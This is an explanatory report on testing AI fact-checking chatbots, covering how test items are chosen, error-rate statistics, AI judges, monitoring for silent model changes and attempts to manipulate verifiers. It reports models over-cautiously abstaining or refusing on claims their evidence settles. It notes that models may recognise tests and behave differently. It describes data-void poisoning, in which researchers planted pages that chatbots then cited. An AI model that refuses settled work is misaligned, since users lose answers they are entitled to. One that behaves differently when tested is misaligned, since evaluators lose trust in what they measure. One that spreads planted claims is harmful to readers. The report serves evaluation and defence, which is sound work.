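Language models learn from text that includes published fact-checks, so an item taken from an archive may test a model's memory, and a service with web search can look the answer up. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used PolitiFact's archive. In that study, 44% and 46% of the responses from two OpenAI models with web search linked to the article that served as the answer key. This helps a reader asking about an old rumour, but it reveals little about how the models would handle a rumour that no one has checked yet.

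Testers can use events after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, as items that should be new to it, but the model may still answer some questions about them correctly without searching. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) used facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any model tested. One model still answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching, presumably by inference or luck. Testers need to measure how often a model is right without searching before they credit a service with finding the answers.

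Operators' stated cutoffs can also mislead. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that the factual accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell to chance ten quarters before its stated cutoff. Models' own reports of what they know are no more reliable. GPT-5 answered 76% of a set of facts correctly but reported knowing only 38%. This weakens the screening in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), which relied on a model's own reports to confirm that it had no specific knowledge of the test claims.

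The safest test items are claims that began to circulate this week. The tester asks the verifier about them now, saves the dated answers and scores them once the facts are settled. This also tests the verifier on breaking news, when little evidence is available. Archives cannot reproduce those conditions because more evidence has since accumulated.

Test items must also look ordinary, so that neither the verifier nor its operator can tell when it is being tested. Language models' reasoning sometimes includes statements that a prompt looks like a test, and their behaviour can change when it does. An operator who recognises a tester's account could also send that account's questions to a better model. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

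### The app and the developer interface

Full Fact's trial, whose results it published in August 2026, shows why fresh test items are valuable and why it is hard to choose how to access a chatbot. Shortly before publishing each fact-check, reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, then asked again after the article appeared. In five months Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. For instance, most of the models it asked accepted a generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. The 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate because an entry counts once even when four models got it wrong, and the analysis doesn't include the number of questions asked.

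Many answers improved in the second round, often because the chatbot cited Full Fact's own article, but some did not. Grok, for example, withdrew a false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then claimed that he was not the mayor.

Full Fact had reached the models through their APIs, and two of the companies objected. OpenAI said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said the trial had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. X did not respond.

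OpenAI's point about links has some merit, because 27 of the 33 errors before publication concern pictures or video, and a model that cannot open a picture cannot examine it. But in that case the answer should state that the model could not open the picture, and these models gave definite wrong answers. Google's retest is weaker evidence because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when Full Fact's articles on the claims were already available to search. The models were also not all old, since seven of the 33 errors involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to Google's newest generation at the time.

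The companies are still right that testing the API cannot replace testing the app. Either may perform better, since Renault and colleagues found that Grok did better through the API than in public. A tester therefore has to try both. The public uses the app, while firms that build their own services use the API, which usually lets them request a particular version of the model.

A test also needs to put the same question to the app more than once, because its answers can vary. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a report by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined what Grok told people on X about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport during the 2025 war. Users asked about the video 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. Of the replies posted before a Community Note appeared, 31% said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite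 answers within the same minute, so a tester who asked only once would have recorded a misleading success or failure.

### Four calculations

Suppose the librarians find 20 errors in a random sample of 400 items, an error rate of 5%. The standard error is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400, or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 7%. A rival service with a 7% error rate on another 400 items would not be clearly worse. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

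A perfect score leaves doubt as well. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 items would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result on 300 items is thus compatible with a true rate near 1%, which would still mean 10,000 wrong verdicts for every million requests. (A shortcut is to divide three by the number of items.)

The third calculation gives the probability that a claim is false when the verifier labels it false. It uses 1,000 claims, of which 10% are false, and a verifier that is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims.

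| | Actually false | Actually true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "false" | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Labelled "true" | 10 | 810 | 820 |

Although the verifier is 90% accurate, half of the claims it labels "false" are actually true. True claims are so much more common than false ones that the small share it mislabels equals the number of false claims it correctly identifies.

Testers should report a verifier's results for true and false claims separately, along with the mix they expect in practice, because the share of its flags that are mistaken depends on that mix. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a check of GPT-5.4 on PolitiFact claims. The model flagged 90.8% of the false or mostly false claims as misleading, but it correctly cleared only 65.7% of the true or mostly true ones. About nine in ten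 claims in that collection were false, so only about 4% of the model's flags were mistaken. If one in ten claims were false, the same two rates would make 77% of its flags mistaken. That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because everyday true claims may be easier than the ones PolitiFact chooses to check.

The fourth problem is that the answer key contains mistakes. Suppose a verifier is right on 95% of yes-or-no claims, the answer key is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). The verifier therefore scores 86%, and even a perfect one would score only 90%.

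A tester who knows how accurate the labels are can correct a measured score of 86% to a true accuracy of 95%, but only if the verifier's errors are independent of the labellers' errors. A verifier that had learned to copy the labellers' mistakes would score 100% while being right 90% of the time, and the correction would overstate its accuracy even more. The study of Grok and Perplexity found that human fact-checkers often disagree with one another, so label error is a serious concern on contested claims.

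### What current tests find

Results depend heavily on the task. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots with new questions about the news on each of 14 days and collected 12,600 answers. On average, 88.1% were correct, and the best models reached about 95%. Gemini 3 Flash made an error about once in 22 questions, and GPT-5 about once in seven. People tend to trust a service that is right 95% of the time more than one that is right 70% of the time, so they may be less prepared for its mistakes.

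Models do worse when they have to say whether a bare claim is true. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) covers seven commercial models and 800 claims, and reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones, so guessing scores 50%. With information about the poster removed, scores ranged from 62% for GPT-5.4 mini to 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 68% to 70% of the true claims false. Given their scores, they must have caught over 90% of the false claims, so they would have looked excellent on a test made up only of false claims.

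Stronger models can also err by declining to answer. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark that limits models to the evidence available at a given date, includes 1,390 fake claims from November 2025 that the supplied evidence explicitly contradicted. GPT-5.2 labelled 83% of them fake, and over-cautious refusals were the main source of error for models of this class.

A narrower task is to decide whether a document supports a given sentence. The standard public test is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven datasets. As of 15 November 2026, the best average balanced accuracy was about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company makes the top-ranked engine, report 79.51% against 79.45% for the next system, and they acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. Their 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5% despite the large number of claims, because the average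 gives a dataset of 358 claims the same weight as one of 16,371.

Two of the models inside the engine, when used alone, accepted about 89% of the supported sentences but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. Scores also vary widely around the average, from about 90% on one dataset to about 60% on ExpertQA, where the seven systems that Hobbs and Hinson compare all fall between 59% and 61%. When systems from different makers all do little better than guessing, the items may be very hard or the labels may be unreliable, and the scores alone can't show which. Anyone can download the test with its answers, so some of the models may have trained on it.

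### Where the errors arise

An operator cannot tell from an overall score what to fix. DeVerna and colleagues addressed this by varying what the 15 models in their trial could consult. The models had to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many of the claims with a given rating a model finds and how often it is right when it assigns that rating. Each rating counts equally, however rare.

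Without help, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions built to reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o, but Google's models did worse with it and almost never cited a page. DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, and the best score rose to 0.90. They concluded that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by their reasoning.

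The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The database search placed the matching summary among the first three results 96% of the time, so the models were usually given the official rating. A score of 0.90 shows that they could pick out the relevant article and copy its rating, which is useful when somebody has already checked the claim, but not that they could have reached the rating from the evidence. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence about current ones.

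In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tracked 193 claims based on Wikipedia and 100 real-world claims through each stage of fact-checking. They recorded which passages the search found, which of those reached the judging model, what verdict the model gave and whether any later rule changed it. They ran the same claims twice, first against small collections containing only passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, then against millions of passages from Wikipedia and the web.

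With the small collections, one search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, yet the system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. It answered "not enough information" for 34 settled claims, although the judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18 it gave a verdict, but an automatic safety rule replaced it with an abstention.

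One of the 18 concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge had the right passage and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". Other rules caused errors themselves. One, meant to check claims about who said what, was triggered by certain verbs, so it treated a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" as a report of somebody's words. On the real-world claims, the rules together cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, compared with 66 for always answering "refuted".

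With the full collections, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on one set of Wikipedia claims, from 74% to 57% on the other, and from 65% to 36% on the real-world claims. The table counts the errors on claims for which annotators had identified evidence.

| What went wrong | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search did not find the evidence | 0 | 28 |
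| Evidence found but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Evidence reached the judge, verdict still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because for real-world claims in the full collections the researchers could check only whether the cited web pages were retrieved, not whether the relevant passages were. The table also omits most of the loss on the Wikipedia claims, which came from claims that Wikipedia does not settle. The system correctly abstained on 49 of 65 such claims in the small collections but on only 14 in the full ones, where nearly all its errors were definite verdicts. The additional text seems to have made the judge give definite verdicts too readily.

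So retrieval and judgement both matter, and which matters more depends on how hard the evidence is to find. An operator who pays for better search when the judge or a safety rule is at fault will gain little. Pavlíček and colleagues used a small open model and claims they had already used to develop their system, so the exact proportions may not hold for commercial services. Ten other runs, in which different models judged identical evidence, suggest that unwarranted caution is common. Every model sometimes abstained on a settled claim, at rates from 8% to 38%, although the researchers did not confirm that the evidence in those runs was complete. When they sent the main judge the same 293 requests a second time, it changed its verdict on 20.

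### Who tests the tester

A known-answer test moves trust from the verifier to whoever wrote the answer key. That person can also be wrong, and checking their answers requires another key. The philosophical objection from the first section is also a practical problem here, because reliable labels are slow and expensive to produce, which makes it very tempting to let a model write them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 test cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper concedes that for most of the test, its figures measure agreement with that model.

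An AI judge can still help if humans check part of its work. Suppose humans label a small set of a verifier's answers as right or wrong, and a judge labels both those answers and a much larger set. The tester takes the judge's average score on the large set and adds the average difference on the small set (human score minus judge score). This correction removes the judge's bias, however large. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that builds the judge's rates of false alarms and correct detections into the estimate.

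Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labour such corrections can save. Even with unlimited judge labels, the best possible unbiased method reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human scores and the judge's scores. They proved that if the judge agrees with the humans at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, ρ² cannot exceed one half and the factor is at most two. In that case, 400 human labels combined with any number of judge verdicts are equivalent to at most 800 human labels alone.

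The saving in human labels is usually smaller. If a verifier and a judge are each right on 95% of yes-or-no claims and their errors are independent, the formula gives a factor of 1.81, so 400 human labels count as about 724. If the judge also makes half of the verifier's mistakes, the same 400 labels count as only about 516. In experiments on two standard benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one.

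They also show that a judge that agrees with humans 95% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's score by five points. If that bias differs between models, the judge can rank them in the wrong order. Reliably ranking models two points apart would take agreement above 99%. The limit of two does not apply when judging is much easier than the task itself, as when a judge only has to confirm that a quotation appears on a page, or when the judge is clearly better than the model under test. Sampling different kinds of item separately can also help somewhat. But for a new verifier that may be better than any available judge, people still have to establish a large part of the answers.

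Testing laboratories have long faced the same regress, since a laboratory that measures lead in water can't prove its accuracy by measuring more water. In proficiency testing, an outside provider sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value, which is the provider's best estimate of the correct result. The international standard for these providers is ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023). Its final draft requires them to plan against collusion, ensure that nobody benefits from learning the assigned values early, and tell participants to treat the test samples like routine ones. Reports must cover every participant's results. Providers normally announce a round in advance but may omit the notice where the design calls for it.

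In fact-checking, the participants would be the organisations that test verifiers. Suppose five of them receive the same 100 claims and a chatbot's answers to them. Four find between four and seven errors, and the fifth finds fifteen. The fifth may have been careless, or it may have caught errors the others missed, and reviewing each disputed answer should reveal which. The comparison gives every tester a reason to be careful, and readers can see how much a published error rate depends on who did the scoring.

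The five could agree and still be wrong, as the shared errors in the logarithm tables show. The standard allows a provider to use a consensus of results as the assigned value, but requires the provider to estimate that value's uncertainty. A fact-checking scheme could avoid relying on consensus by including plenty of items that a document settles, such as the laboratory's report on the town's water. Any reader could then check the answer in the document without relying on another verifier. No such record exists for claims about motives or blame, so testers can only report how far they disagree on them.

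Nobody appears to run a proficiency testing scheme for AI fact-checking yet. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends proficiency testing under the 2023 standard for bodies that assess AI companies, modeled on the testing of forensic laboratories. The closest existing practice is a series of exercises in which national AI safety institutes jointly tested models in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published exercise after the third.

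## Detecting change in the verifier over time

A test of a verification service shows only how it performed on the days of the test. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early demonstration that a model's performance can change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% in March to 51% in June. The chatbot that the county librarians tested could change just as much after they recommend it, and the operator may not tell them. They have to keep testing it and work out why any verdict changes.

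### Why a verdict changes

Suppose the chatbot marks the claim about the town's water "refuted" on Monday and "supported" on Tuesday. The cause may be a new model, new instructions, random variation between runs, or a change in the search index (the stored pages that a search engine draws on). Or the laboratory may have published a failed test on Tuesday morning, in which case the new verdict is correct.

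| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Ask again several times within the hour, each time in a new chat | The answers differ among themselves |
| A change in the world | Have a person check the latest evidence | The correct verdict is now different |
| A changed search index | Turn search off and paste in the pages saved on Monday | Monday's verdict returns |
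| A new model | Put the question and the saved pages to the old and new versions through the API | Only the new version gives Tuesday's verdict |
| New instructions | Run the same API comparison | Both versions give Monday's verdict, and only the app gives Tuesday's |

Repeating the question is the cheapest test, so it should come first. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), explains that identical requests can produce different results because servers process many people's requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic, and because successive requests may go to different hardware. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on managing model updates, describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent change in the infrastructure,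 but random variation explains it just as well unless the researchers ran the task several times on each day.

When a verifier's verdict changes, it can be hard to tell whether new evidence or a new model caused the change. In Full Fact's trial, many chatbots improved after the charity published its fact-checks. Full Fact had requested ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying an exact version, so a new model could have caused some of those improvements, though probably not those where the chatbot cited Full Fact's article. Including some claims whose correct verdicts can't change, such as who won an election in 1966, helps because news can't explain a changed verdict on those claims.

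Outsiders find it hardest to tell a new model from new instructions, because they can do so only if the operator still offers the old version and the app runs a model that is also available through the API. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) shows how much change an ordinary user can detect. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, he asked five consumer chatbot set-ups to score 40 US presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms. The scores are policy judgements with no agreed correct answer, but he found three changes of a kind that could equally affect factual verdicts.

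On 27 September, Mistral moved his account to a new interface. At first, the main visible difference was a new name for the private chat mode. The chatbot's comments on the presidential actions grew from about 31 characters to 90, and its average confidence in those scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Mistral's release notes described the move but did not name the model behind the new service.

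Claude Sonnet 5's output changed for six days. It gave the end date of its training data as August 2026 instead of January, wrote comments that were about 16% longer and rated the reforms as less contested. On one day in the middle of this period, it answered "January" again and returned to its usual style. Vasilyev infers that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

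The change in Claude Opus 5 was harder to explain. On five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, the share of actions that Opus 5 scored zero, or neutral, rose from its normal level of no more than 2.5% to 8% at one setting and 14% at another. The model reported the same training date as before, its comments stayed the same length, and Anthropic's published instructions had not changed. Vasilyev could establish that the judgements had changed but not why.

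### Running a daily panel

To catch such changes, the librarians put together a panel of 200 questions with known answers. Every morning they asked the service each question in a new chat, with the same wording. The prompts should stay identical because varying them adds noise that looks like drift. In Vasilyev's tests, two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, and he attributes most of that increase to having shuffled the list of items overnight.

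The librarians store each answer in full, with the time, any version name the service displays, and copies of the pages it linked to. They will need those copies if they later suspect that the search index caused a change in verdict. A program then compares each verdict with the previous day's, and people read only the answers whose verdicts have changed.

Testing often matters more than using a large set of tests for catching brief changes in a model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes an automated system that repeatedly queries OpenAI and DeepSeek models and publishes the results online. Each round takes about ten days, so a change as brief as the one in Opus 5 could begin and end within a single round. GardenBench is much smaller, with about a hundred everyday tasks, and a complete daily run across models from seven companies costs less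 than $50. During a trial in late July 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw signs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days. On 29 July, the day after the trial ended, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release.

Panel questions become less useful over time because the correct answer changes, readers stop asking them, someone publishes the answer, or a developer trains a model on it. The librarians might replace ten questions a month, which would renew the whole panel in 20 months. They run each new question alongside the old ones for a few weeks before counting it, and they compare two dates using only the questions they asked on both. Otherwise an easier batch of questions would look like an improvement in the service.

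### Setting the alarm

Suppose the service normally gets 8 of the 200 questions wrong, or 4%. If errors were independent, the standard deviation of the daily error count would be the square root of 200 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 2.8. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which means 17 or more errors. Chance alone would produce such a count on about 0.3% of days, or roughly once a year.

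This rule catches a sudden collapse but usually misses a modest decline. If the average number of errors rises by half, to 12, the count reaches 17 on only about 9% of days, so the librarians would wait about 11 days on average for an alarm.

A running sum detects small, lasting changes sooner. Each day the librarians subtract 10 from the number of errors, because 10 is halfway between the normal 8 and the 12 they want to detect. They add the result to a total, which they keep at or above zero, and raise an alarm when it reaches 11. When errors are at their normal level, the daily result averages minus 2, so the total keeps returning to zero. If errors rise to 12 a day, the total grows by about 2 a day and reaches 11 in about six days.

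The librarians can use both rules together, but each added alarm means more false alarms. If they divided the panel into ten topics and gave each its own alarm with a 0.3% chance of going off on a normal day, they would get a false alarm about once a month.

### Comparing each question with itself

These calculations treat each day's answers as a new sample, but the questions are the same every day, and a service that misjudges a claim on Monday will usually misjudge it on Tuesday. In the extreme case, the answers never vary and the count is exactly 8 every day. If the service then starts getting four more questions wrong every day, the count rises to 12 and stays there. That is too low to set off the single-day alarm at 17, but the running sum passes 11 on the sixth day. The librarians should therefore base their limits on the variation they observe in the first few weeks, which will probably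 be smaller than the formula predicts.

Running the same 200-claim panel every day for thirty days produces 6,000 answers, but they estimate the service's overall error rate less precisely than answers on 6,000 different claims would.

Paired comparison takes advantage of this dependence. Treated as separate samples, 8 errors and 12 errors out of 200 differ by 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is no evidence of change. But comparing the same results question by question might show that four verdicts went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. If the changes were due only to chance, either direction would be equally likely, and all four would go from right to wrong one time in 16. That is not conclusive, but the librarians now need to repeat only four questions. If the service used to answer each of them correctly 95% of the time and now gets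 each wrong five times in a row, random variation is no longer a plausible explanation.

Paired comparison can also reveal a change that leaves the total score the same, as when a new model corrects six errors and makes six new ones. An overall score can hide differences between kinds of task. *Test Before You Deploy* found that switching between versions of Claude left some kinds of programming task stable but often broke tasks that required a strict data format.

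When something affects the whole service for a day, all that day's answers change together, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. Vasilyev avoided this by calculating one average per day and checking how often a random division of the days would produce a difference as large as the observed one. For Sonnet, he checked all 475,020 ways of choosing 6 days out of 29. He had identified Opus's five unusual days by looking at the data, so a test of those days would have been biased. He instead compared all days before the successor's release with all days from the release onward, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

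### Full Fact's daily questions

The closest public equivalent to the librarians' panel is Full Fact's benchmark. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first report, from October 2026, covers 22 questions whose repeated answers the staff annotated by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on matters of democratic importance.

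Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. But besides the outdated answers, Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, since each is worth 4.5 percentage points. The benchmark is useful because it repeats them, which can expose instability that a single test would miss. The repetition also makes it expensive, because asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces about 1,500 answers per model.

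Two of the criteria, consistency and timeliness, can conflict, because a service should give materially the same answer over time but must change it on the day the policy changes. A tester therefore needs a dated answer key, so that a service loses marks for changing its answer too early or too late but not for changing it on time. Because Full Fact has published its questions and benchmark answers, anyone can check the scoring, but later reports in the series will need some new questions.

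### Detecting changes that nobody announced

Running a full panel every hour would be costly, so researchers have developed cheaper tests that show only whether something has changed. Most work through an API. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuate, so the test compares averages over several requests. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of additional training.

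The researchers then used it to check 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model) every hour for more than four months. The provider Fireworks had nine likely changes, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. Chutes, which had the most endpoints in the study, had 11, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating a set of benchmark questions. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

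A newer method needs only the text of the reply. For most prompts, one next token is clearly the likeliest and remains so after a small change to the model. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and even a tiny change can make one of them be chosen every time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these nearly tied prompts border inputs. The method finds them by sending short random prompts three times each, with the model set to choose its likeliest token, and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

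Researchers monitored each endpoint by recording 50 replies to each of five border inputs, then collecting three new replies to each input every day. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, an unchanged model would give the same reply three times on a quarter of days, but it would do this for all five prompts only about once in a thousand days. The researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days. In 23 days they found such changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, one of which was confirmed by the public change log of the provider, Together AI. The method can't be used on every endpoint, since a wider search found no border inputs for 22% of those it tested.

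If a model's weights are public, a tester can run an authentic copy and compare it with the provider's. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed such a comparison in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, using queries that a provider can't easily recognise as a test. For apps that return only prose, *You've Changed* (2025) proposes measuring the linguistic features of the answers. That might have caught Sonnet's longer comments, but it could have missed the episode in Opus 5, when judgements changed but comment length didn't.

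None of these methods shows whether the verdicts have become worse. They are most useful as a trigger, with the librarians running the full panel as soon as one detects a change. A change in the search index can still go undetected, because a reply to the letter "x" involves no search. Some faults are also intermittent. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that peak, a tester who asked each question once would have met the fault about one time in six and could easily have mistaken it for random variation.

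### When the answers stop changing

A service can also become wrong when the facts change and its answers don't. The consumer organisation Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and that ChatGPT directed people to a pensions advice service that no longer existed. Testing a service only on permanent facts would not reveal this problem. The panel also needs questions whose answers change on a known date, such as those about tax rates and office-holders, and the librarians should record how many days the service takes to update its answers.

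The clearest case is Grokipedia, which is a source rather than a verifier. xAI launched this encyclopedia, which its AI writes and edits, in October 2025. Readers can suggest corrections, and in the early months the system typically ruled on them within about three minutes. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the system appeared to have made no changes between 24 April and early August.

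People testing Grokipedia's handling of suggested edits first wondered whether it was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested an uncontroversial update, that SpaceX had listed its shares on the stock market in June. It stayed in the queue, as their earlier suggestions had. They then examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. Grokipedia might still have been revising articles without showing it, so they also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. None of the articles' text had changed.

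The site's own records were misleading. Some edits that an earlier archive listed as approved now appeared as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had removed the passages they were attached to, though in several cases the article still contained the correction. As with the Soviet encyclopaedia, only copies outside the publisher's control showed what had happened.

The effects can reach people who never open Grokipedia. An analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, cited by DiResta and Robertson, found about 356,000 citations of the site in AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Even a chatbot with a new model and a good search engine can give an outdated verdict if the page it finds has not changed since April.

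### What operators can do

Operators could make much of this detection work unnecessary, most simply by attaching a version number to every answer. Full Fact notes that it can't tell which version of a chatbot people are using in an app. The version number should cover the instructions and the search system as well as the model, since a change to any of them can alter a verdict.

Dated change notices and published instructions help outsiders explain what they observe. Vasilyev could connect the change in Mistral's answers to its release notes, and Anthropic's published instructions gave him a reason to look elsewhere for the cause of the change in Opus 5. Neither measure proves that the operator is running what it describes, and an insider who alters the instructions without permission is unlikely to publish the new ones.

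An operator can also offer fixed versions that customers can keep using after newer ones appear. But according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, customers have no practical way to confirm that a fixed version has stayed the same. The change confirmed in Together AI's log involved a model with a version number in its name, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. From 29 January 2026, Together sent requests for this 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Together disclosed this in the log, but a customer who didn't read it would have kept requesting the old name and receiving the new model's answers.

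A version that really is fixed becomes outdated. If 1% of the facts that readers ask about change each month, a model without search would be out of date on about 11% of them after a year, nearly three times the 4% error rate in the librarians' example. Search reduces the problem, but the verdicts then depend on an index that changes, and the model may still mistake an old page for a current one. A frozen version also keeps any faults that the developer has repaired in later versions.

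A reasonable compromise is to keep the fixed version in service while running the panel on its replacement for a week or two. The operator compares the two versions question by question, investigates every verdict that has changed from right to wrong, and announces the date of the switch. If the old version remains available for some months after the switch, outsiders can repeat the comparison with their own questions.

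## Protecting the verifier from manipulation

A service's verdicts can drift unintentionally, but some people also try to change them. Their influence depends on what they have access to. Most outsiders can only publish pages and wait for the service to find them. A few publish so much that their text ends up in models' training data. A company or politician whose statements are being checked has written part of the evidence. The operator's staff and owner can alter the service itself, and a government can decide which services its citizens may use.

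### Planted sources

The easiest way to manipulate a verifier is to publish a false page on a subject where nothing contradicts it. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which a search finds little or no reliable material. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids in areas such as health, law and politics, published a single page to fill each one, and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the made-up claims. The planted page appeared in 156 of 504 answers (31%), nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used it carried any warning.

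The site hosting a planted page mattered more than which chatbot was asked. Pages on a site more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers, while pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared. Wording questions sceptically did little to protect users. The planted page appeared 28% of the time with sceptical wording and 31% with neutral wording, a difference small enough to be chance.

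These figures come from tests on claims that almost no other page covered, and every question contained the planted terms, so the rate for ordinary requests must be far lower. A page can also appear in an answer without changing the model's conclusion. But breaking news was the most vulnerable of the five kinds of void that Guerra and colleagues tested, and people often turn to a verification service when a story has just broken.

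### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign involves Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a NewsGuard audit, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put false claims from the network to ten leading chatbots. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave inconclusive replies in the rest.

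Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network targets chatbots rather than human readers. They pointed to its output of some 3.6 million articles in 2024, a count that Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) attributes to the American Sunlight Project. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

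Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from several accounts in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers about three well-known falsehoods that reputable outlets had already debunked. If the network had biased the chatbots towards its sites, they argue, those sites should have turned up across all kinds of question. They think the chatbots cited Pravda for lack of better sources.

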